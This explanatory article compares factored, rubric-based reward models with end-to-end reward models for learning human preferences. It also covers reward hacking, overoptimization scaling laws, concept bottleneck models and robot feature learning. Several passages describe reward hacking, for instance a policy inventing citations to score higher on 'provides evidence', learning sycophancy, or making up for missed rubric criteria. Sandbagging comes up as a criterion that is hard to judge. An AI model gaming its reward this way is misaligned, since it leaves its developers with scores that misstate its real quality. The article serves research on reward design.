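# Learning human preferences as separate components or end to end

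## Two ways to learn what people prefer

Preference learning, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of training a system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. Most people can still read two answers and say which they like better. Developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would find the response. They then use that number to train another model, the policy, which writes the responses.

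A reward model can take two forms. An end-to-end reward model learns only from overall judgments, so its training data show which response people preferred but not why. A factored reward model scores several named components separately, such as factual accuracy, honesty and brevity, and then combines the scores into one reward using a rule called the weighting. The end-to-end form is the older standard for chat models. The factored form became more common from late 2024, when developers adopted rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, usually weighted, for checking a response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

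### From pairwise judgments to a number

People supply comparisons and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to other rewards. The model also cannot reproduce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because it assigns each response a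 single number.

To build an end-to-end reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that returns a single number. The network scores both responses in a comparison, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response has a much higher reward than the other, and it grows as the other response's reward rises relative to the preferred one's. Each training step raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. This change is larger when the model had given the human choice a lower probability.

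### Training a policy, and what goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward to train a policy. Lambert outlines three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model. Finally, they let the policy write responses, score those responses with the reward model, and adjust the policy toward the ones that scored well. Most implementations subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models produce identical distributions of text and grows as the distributions become more different.

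Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. The policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192. Researchers like best-of-n for experiments because it avoids the many settings of a reinforcement learning run.

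Both methods search for responses with a high reward, but the reward is only an estimate of what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the search raises the reward while the quality it stands for falls or stagnates. For example, if the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, the policy writes longer answers that are no better. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) first formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Over the set of all policies that sample their responses, as language models do, only trivial proxies are unhackable, such as a reward that never varies. This is also true of rewards that are split into parts. A hackable reward need not do any harm in practice, however. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*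 (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether the policy one actually gets is better or worse than before, so this has to be measured.

The standard measurement of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized the policy for a small model's score, called the proxy score, and used the large model's score, called the gold score, only to check the result. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square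 root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. They fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it held for samples of up to 60,000. In their setup, the KL penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises by only about 40 percent over this 500-fold range. The labels again came from a model, not people. The theory behind the curve is also deliberately simple. It assumes that every response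 has its own independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models do generalize from one response to another, and end-to-end and factored designs differ in what they generalize.

### Splitting the reward

A factored reward model computes

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, c(x, y) the list of component scores and w(x) the list of weights. The dot means that each score is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. The weights may be the same for every prompt, or they may depend on it, so that safety counts for more in a question about poisons than in one about algebra.

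Suppose that, for the same question, answer A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on clarity, and answer B scores 0.6 on accuracy and 0.9 on clarity. Accuracy has a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1.

r(A) = 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.1

r(B) = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.7

The difference is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that six in ten readers will choose A. With equal weights, B would win by 1.5 to 1.3. A scores higher only when the weight on accuracy is more than five thirds of the weight on clarity.

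Now suppose a reader chooses A. An end-to-end learner gets the two texts and the label "A preferred". Training raises A's reward and lowers B's, using any features of the texts that the network can detect. Accuracy may be one of them, but if A is also longer or more flattering, length or flattery explains the label just as well, and only further comparisons can distinguish them. A factored learner with fixed component scores can change only the weights on those scores. A leads by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on clarity, so a training step on the same loss raises the accuracy weight and lowers the clarity weight in the proportion 3 to 5, and changes nothing else. This restriction is a strength if the list of components is right. If the reader chose A because it was funny, and humor is not on the list, the factored learner will still raise the accuracy weight.

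The two parts of a factored model can learn from different labels. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained the component scores on absolute ratings from eight datasets, in which annotators had graded single responses on a total of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It then froze that part of the model and trained a small network to set the weights for each prompt, using ordinary pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry loss. Absolute ratings contain information that pairwise labels lack. For example, a pair of responses graded 1 and 5 gets the same pairwise label as a pair graded 2 and 3.

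Other factored models need no training for the component scores. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to grade each response on 13 named features, added the response's length, and fitted the 14 weights by logistic regression on the differences between paired responses. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum in place of the network's single output. The pairwise labels were used only to fit those weights. For comparison, they also trained an end-to-end model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of labels.

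### Designs between the extremes

Most systems combine the two approaches, and they differ in how much of the reward comes from people's overall judgments and how much from whoever wrote the list of components. At one extreme, a system learns a single scalar reward entirely from the judgments. Methods close to this extreme still let the judgments decide what matters, but look for the components afterwards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), for example, starts from a finished set of preference data and derives written principles that explain it, which people can then read for signs of bias.

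When a model learns weights for named attributes, as Go and colleagues' model does, the developer chooses the attributes and the judgments determine how much each one counts. The list can be long. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scored criteria. They used 89 of these and fitted the weights to rankings that a language model produced using the constitution as a guide.

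Rubrics written for one prompt at a time are at the far end. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. In the version with explicit weights, a judge (a language model prompted to score responses) decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with weights set by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. The method never compares two responses, and human judgment enters through the reference answer and the four weights.

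A weighted sum of this kind is the default in rubric-based training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). The factored reward is still a single number. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to training that compresses complex human aims into one score, so that very different responses score the same. Factoring does this compression with weights that people can inspect. In the example above, an answer with 0.7 on accuracy and 1.0 on clarity would also earn 3.1, and anyone who reads the weights can see that they allow this trade-off and decide whether it is a good one.

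### The case for each design

Supporters of factored rewards make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that factored rewards generalize better. Go and colleagues argue that a model limited to a few features, chosen because they plausibly matter, has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should be more reliable on new responses and under optimization. The second is that factored rewards make oversight easier by helping people give and check feedback on work that is hard to judge as a whole. "Is this text informative?" is easier than "is this text preferable?", both for a language model to answer and for a person to check. The third is that the finished reward is easier to audit, meaning that someone can find out what it rewards and change that. Gaebler and colleagues note that when a reward is learned from overall judgments,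 changing priorities generally means collecting new judgments, whereas a developer with named weights can edit a weight. This hope predates language-model rewards and also underlies concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then make their final prediction from those alone.

The main worry about end-to-end rewards is that a single number can hide incentives that nobody wants a policy to learn. Human judgments can favor sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a reward model fitted to those judgments can reproduce it. A preference for longer responses is the other standard example. Naming the components does not remove such incentives by itself. Wang and colleagues found that most of the component scores in their 19-part model were strongly correlated with verbosity, and they had to subtract a correction from each. They could see the problem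 because verbosity was one of the components they scored.

The list of components in a factored reward may be incomplete. Gaebler and colleagues warn that changing the weight on a listed behavior may then shift unlisted ones in ways nobody controls. Some gaps are hard to avoid. The content that a good answer needs can be written down, but *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that the ways an answer can go wrong cannot be enumerated, so rubrics tend to hold many items that reward adding material and few that penalize errors. A list can also be gamed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Researchers disagree on how much this matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimization than holistic reward models, while *Reward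 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the combined rubric score as one more proxy for a policy to exploit.

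## Choosing the components

Building a factored reward starts with choosing which components to score. This choice limits every later step, because no weighting can make up for a component that has no score. People write some lists of components, and language models write others. An algorithm can also produce a list by searching existing preference data for the factors that seem to have driven the choices.

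### Lists that people write

The shortest lists apply the same few components to every response. HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, has five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Human annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 on every component. UltraFeedback, a larger dataset from 2023, has four: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 did the grading. A higher score on any UltraFeedback component is meant to be better, but HelpSteer2's complexity and verbosity scores only describe a response, and the weighting determines whether they count for or against it.

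Fixed lists are easy to reuse, but they are coarse. "Correctness" covers both a wrong date in a history answer and a missed heart attack in a medical one. Criteria written for a single prompt can be far more specific. HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, uses such criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a physician can penalize a dangerous statement as well as reward a useful one.

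HealthBench is a test, but a training reward can use the same format. The obstacle is the experts' time, because training a policy on 100,000 prompts would take 20 times as many rubrics as HealthBench has.

### Criteria that models write

Language models can write criteria for any number of prompts, as they did for Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific questions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how good such criteria are by comparing them with criteria from human experts. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks and kept only pairs that were hard to judge. A pair qualified, for example, if the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or had better formatting or a more confident tone.

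A team of nine expert annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each prompt. Two annotators worked independently and a senior reviewer merged their versions. They saw the prompt but not the responses, so they could not tailor the checks to the answer they liked. Seven language models then chose the better response in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric that the model had written itself, and with the human rubric. Four of the seven scored as follows, in percent correct:

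| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven models were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Generating more criteria did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 percent with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8 percent with 32, when guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with only two of the human checks. On a sample of 100 pairs, human judges were also more accurate with human rubrics (92 percent) than with rubrics written by Gemini (61 percent).

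Zhang and colleagues also matched the two kinds of rubric item by item. Five methods of prompting a model for criteria recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human checks. Between 54 and 76 percent of the models' checks matched nothing in the human rubric. An unmatched check may still be sensible, but some were harmful. One user wanted code that would convert every possible SQL query into the format of another database, which is not realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and was written as if full coverage were possible, so it favored a response that falsely claimed to handle every case.

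The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose theirs to mislead judges. The models also worked from the prompt alone, while Gunjal and colleagues gave their models a reference answer. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Models also tend to write more criteria than they need. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted up to three criteria from each model-written rubric in a training set and retrained a judge on the rest. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from the 95.65 percent it reached with the full rubrics. In their own method, a model is given both responses and the one people preferred. It compares them, quoting passages as evidence, and then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. The method discards any rubric that does not lead a judge to choose the preferred response.

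Here the model sees both responses, whereas RubricBench does not let its annotators see them. Seeing both keeps the list of criteria short and relevant. However, a criterion written to explain a known verdict may be a rationalization, and the filter cannot catch this because a good rationalization also leads to the known verdict.

### Components recovered from preference data

Other methods look for components across a whole dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* treats the task as compression, using a five-step algorithm to find a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce as many of the original labels as possible.

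1. A language model reads each pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labeled pairs. For each pair it votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant".
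5. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

A model names the components, and each name is tested on whether it predicts people's choices. The researchers first tried this on small artificial datasets built from three known rules, and the recovered principles were often close to those rules. They then used real human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, where the principles did not improve accuracy because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the labels without them. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels on its own and 66 percent with the recovered principles. Without steps 4 and 5, judges did no better than chance on the reversed labels.

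A principle that predicts the labels may not be the reason annotators chose them. Some lists of principles recovered from the original AlpacaEval labels included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which few annotators would have applied on purpose. Several quite different lists can also fit the same data equally well.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the components first and name them afterwards. Their method, WIMHF, converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. The autoencoder learns 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong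 and writes a name for it, such as "uses emojis". To check the name, a second model applies it to 300 other pairs, and WIMHF keeps the name only if the second model's answers correlate significantly with the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

The features predicted people's choices fairly well, achieving about two thirds of an end-to-end reward model's improvement over guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.672 across the datasets and the reward model averaged 0.766. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

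WIMHF can find components that no developer would have thought to list. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators were politically center or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The component's name was accurate, but a developer who took it to mean that the annotators disliked environmentalism would have been wrong.

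These results lack an important component, accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. They did this partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. A developer who derives a list of components this way would have to add accuracy by hand.

*Decomposed Reward Models* go furthest from human-written lists, because nobody has to name the components at all. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, took about 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes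 a component:

c_k(x, y) = w_k · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and response and w_k is the k-th direction. To fit the reward to a new user, the method takes a few of the user's comparisons and gives more weight to the directions that predict them better.

Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions on labeled categories of preference. With embeddings from a model of 2 billion parameters, the best direction for humor picked the right response 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a single reward trained on the same embeddings. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because they chose the best of 100 directions after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, they set the weights from five comparisons per category, and average accuracy was 90.0 percent, against 71.4 percent for the single reward. But 100 random directions, weighted in the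 same way, reached 84.8 percent, so most of the gain came from having many directions. With a larger model, random directions helped much less, and the method's directions were clearly more accurate.

The evidence that these directions are meaningful components is weaker. The direction that scored best on humor also tied for best on user-friendliness, so neither name describes it fully. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each direction to identify the preference behind it. Their method splits the reward into parts, but someone would still have to name and check those parts before using them for oversight.

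### What makes a good component

Each item on a list needs its own score and weight, wherever the list comes from. In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues set out four requirements for this and used them as a guide in writing their 329 criteria from Claude's constitution.

| Requirement | What it means | What fails it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list includes a broad range of the behaviors that matter | A list of only the political behaviors that the developer wants to adjust | Add items such as accuracy and clarity |
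| Coherence | Each item captures one behavior | "Political balance", which cannot separate an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither | Score left-leaning and right-leaning arguments separately |
| Monotonicity | A higher score always means more of the behavior | One scale that runs from overly soft to overly harsh feedback | Score excessive softness and excessive harshness separately |
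| Judgeability | A grader can score the item from the information available | Deliberate underperformance, which one response cannot reveal without a baseline for the model's abilities | Remove the item |

Coverage applies to the whole list, whereas the other three properties apply to single items. The need for monotonicity is clearest in a weighted sum, where a single weight on a scale from too soft to too harsh always rewards a move toward one end, even though the best feedback is somewhere in between. With a separate item for each extreme, the developer can penalize both.

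The sycophancy item needed a more elaborate fix. Its first version relied on signs such as praise, but praise may be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response from the same model and scores how far the model's judgment shifts. This takes an extra response each time, and only three of the 89 items in the experiments need it.

Recovered components often fail the coherence test. WIMHF learns from differences between two responses, so many of its feature names describe contrasts, such as "provides direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions". A developer who wants to reward direct advice without discouraging clarifying questions cannot do so with one weight on this feature.

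### Can a list ever be complete?

Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet, and some people doubt that any list can meet it. Anthropic gives practical reasons for this doubt in its January 2026 constitution, which replaced an earlier list of standalone principles. The company grants that rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easy to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules cannot anticipate every situation, and applying one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic therefore prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate judgment, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

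Anthropic also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn a broader, unwanted lesson. If training teaches a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not help the person, the model may learn that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. Rubric criteria are more flexible than rules because they can be weighed against each other. But someone still has to write them before seeing the cases they will apply to, so the same concern arises.

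In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an older philosophical argument that human values have many parts and that leaving out even one could ruin the outcome. In one of the essay's examples, a powerful agent that has every human value except the desire for novelty, and so never gets bored, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

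If values are complex, a complete list of them will be long. If they are also fragile, an almost complete list could still lead to a terrible result. This risk depends on how hard the system optimizes. An incomplete list does little harm when someone uses it to choose between two drafts of an email, but Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, sustained optimization of an incomplete list causes harm.

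End-to-end rewards can also have this problem. They have an advantage over a written list because they can learn values that people act on but could not put into words. But they can learn these values only if the values affected choices in the training data.

Defenders of factored rewards can reply that a reward only has to compare responses, so the list need only cover the ways in which those responses differ. This follows from the weighted sum. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

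r(x, A) − r(x, B) = Σ_k w_k(x) · (c_k(x, A) − c_k(x, B))

If two answers score the same on a component, that component doesn't affect the comparison between them, whatever its weight. So a rubric for algebra answers can leave out cruelty if none of the answers is cruel.

There is good evidence that a short list of components can capture much of what people prefer. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. In RubricBench, most of the human rubrics had only 4 to 6 checks, and the best judges using them were right on about 85 percent of difficult pairs. A short list is therefore mostly enough for a single prompt and a fixed set of responses, provided that the right person writes it.

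The case for a fixed list of components is weaker when the responses change. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model told to produce four answers with diverse values, and they varied in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. A list covering the differences in one dataset would have missed much of what varied in the other.

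Rare behaviors are another problem. To choose their 89 active items, Gaebler and colleagues kept those that, in at least one experiment, varied at least as much as a behavior that appears in 10 percent of responses. They also kept any items they planned to adjust. *Inverse Constitutional AI* applies a similar 10 percent cutoff by default. Such cutoffs save money and give more reliable weights, but they would drop even a dangerous behavior if it appeared in only one response in a hundred.

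Training makes both problems worse because it changes the responses. A policy that never invents citations at first may start to if invented citations raise its score on "provides evidence". Its responses then differ in honesty about sources, which a list based on the original responses may not include. Gaebler and colleagues avoided most of this risk by choosing training examples from fixed sets of responses. They leave open what would happen if the policy kept generating new responses and learning from their scores. A developer who trains that way would need to keep checking the new responses for differences that the list does not cover.

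## Training a separate predictor for each concept

After listing the components, a developer needs a way to score each one. Go et al. and Gunjal et al. prompted a language model for the scores. A developer can instead collect labeled examples of each component and train a predictor on them. This approach comes from image recognition, where researchers call the components concepts. They have compared it with end-to-end training on the same images, so their results show what a developer gains from the extra labels.

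### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes an input x and returns one score for each of k concepts. The label predictor, f, takes those k scores and returns the final answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

For a knee x-ray, g might score bone spurs and joint narrowing, and f would turn those scores into a grade for arthritis severity. The label predictor f receives only these concept scores, not the x-ray itself. In a factored reward model, x is a prompt with a response, g produces the component scores, and f is the weighting.

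Image researchers built models like this in the 2000s, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the design into a general recipe. They take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to k units, and add a loss that pulls each unit toward the label for one concept. Every training example needs concept labels c as well as a final label y, but the finished model needs neither for a new input. They tested three training schemes:

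| Scheme | What training minimizes | What f learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g, and separately L_Y(f(c), y) for f | The true concept labels |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g, then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | The finished predictions of g |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) for both at once | The predictions of g as they change |

L_Y is the error in the final answer, and L_C is the error in the concept scores, summed over all k concepts. The schemes differ in whether f can adapt to the mistakes of g. An independent f learns from perfect concept labels but then has to use g's imperfect predictions. A sequential f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g predicts badly. Joint training can also change the concept scores themselves to improve the final answer, and λ controls how closely they must match the concept labels. At λ = 0 the concept labels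 have no effect and the model is end-to-end, while a very large λ gives roughly the sequential scheme. Wang and colleagues' 19-part reward model is sequential, because they froze the component scores before training the weights.

### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tried the three schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as black wings. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors in grades, and the bird errors are the share of photographs the model misidentified.

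| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 |

On x-rays the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the schemes did slightly better than the end-to-end model. On birds the end-to-end model was best, and joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two schemes lost. The difference is probably due to how closely the concepts define the answer. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts directly when they assign a grade, so the concepts come close to defining it, whereas a bird species is not defined by a list of 112 attributes.

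Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task, without making its final answer depend on them. Its error on birds was 0.162, lower than the end-to-end model's 0.175. The concept labels therefore helped with birds, which supports the explanation that the loss of accuracy came from making every answer depend on the predicted concepts.

Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples that a model needs. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as the end-to-end model trained on all of them. On birds, the sequential and independent bottlenecks were less accurate than the end-to-end model at every amount of data. Koh and colleagues worked out when to expect a benefit in a simple case, where the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With enough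 data, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the end-to-end model's is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, σ_Y² is the noise in the final labels and σ_C² is the noise in the concept labels. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input dimensions. If the concept labels have a tenth of the noise of the final labels, the bottleneck has at most 10 percent of the end-to-end model's excess error. If both are equally noisy, the limit rises to about 50 percent, and if the concept labels are ten times noisier, it is 91 percent. So the bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than they can label the answer. The formula also assumes that the list of concepts is complete.

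### Correcting concepts and changing the background

Because f depends only on the concept scores, a person can overwrite a wrong score and get a new answer without retraining. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its f was trained on true labels.

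Joint training can stop corrections from helping. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the concept scores no longer matched the concepts well, and replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped on birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic, because Koh and colleagues assumed that the person correcting the concepts never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

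Correcting a model's concepts does not help if the concept that matters is missing from its list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measuring What Matters* with images of cartoon robots of two invented types, distinguished by a rule the researchers set. An end-to-end network was 88 percent accurate. A concept bottleneck model that used the concepts from the true rule was 84.5 percent accurate, rising to 92.0 percent after the researchers corrected every concept. They then replaced one concept, whether the feet were pointy or flat, with the six foot shapes in the training images. The test images contained four more shapes. Even with every concept on the new list corrected, the model was only 85.7 percent accurate. It classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77 percent of those with new ones.

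Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when a misleading clue stops working. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. In the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The end-to-end model got 62.7 percent of the birds wrong, while the three bottleneck models got between 48 and 50 percent wrong. An attribute such as black wings belongs to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to have the same effect.

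### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

In robotics, the final output can itself be a reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, taught a robot arm to carry a cup the way a person wants, for example by keeping it low and away from a laptop. The usual end-to-end method is deep inverse reinforcement learning. A person guides the arm through the whole task several times, and the method trains a neural network to represent a reward under which those movements are good choices. Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. If the person guides the arm around the laptop, they may want to protect the laptop or may just like curved paths.

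Bobu and colleagues split the problem in two. The person first teaches each component, which they call a feature, with a new kind of input called a feature trace. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the feature is absent. The person gives no numbers, which people are bad at assigning consistently. The trace only shows that the feature gets weaker along the way. A small network φ then learns the feature by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to positions s and s′ on the same trace:

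P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

Every pair of positions on a trace gives one comparison. The average trace had 31 positions, which gives 465 comparisons from one movement of the arm. A second loss term pulls the starting points of all the traces toward one value and the end points toward another.

After teaching the features, the person demonstrates the whole task a few times, and the algorithm uses these demonstrations to fit one weight per feature. It compares how much of each feature appears in the demonstrations and in the movements that the current reward favors, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

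To compare the two methods, Bobu and colleagues wrote three true rewards, which depended on one, two or three features. The two methods received the following human input:

| Features in the true reward | Features first | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 traces and 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
| 2 | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
| 3 | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |

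A demonstration had 64 positions on average, about twice as many as a trace. With three features, the end-to-end method learned from about 1,920 positions and the features-first method from about 1,120. Bobu and colleagues checked the learned rewards at 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from the training data. The end-to-end method eventually learned a good reward with one simple feature, but the features-first method came closer to the true reward with two or three. However, the test suited the features-first method because the true reward was an equally weighted sum of the features the researchers had taught.

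Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people who had never used the method to teach three features in a simulator. The participants' features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. But a whole reward built from these features was not reliably better than the end-to-end reward. Errors in the separate features may have added up. The comparison also put the novices at a disadvantage, because they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, while the end-to-end method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

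The novices' features were still useful when the robot was missing only one feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had designed the method for this situation in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it badly, the robot requests traces of a new feature. The robot can therefore detect that its list of features is incomplete, but only after someone pushes the arm to correct it.

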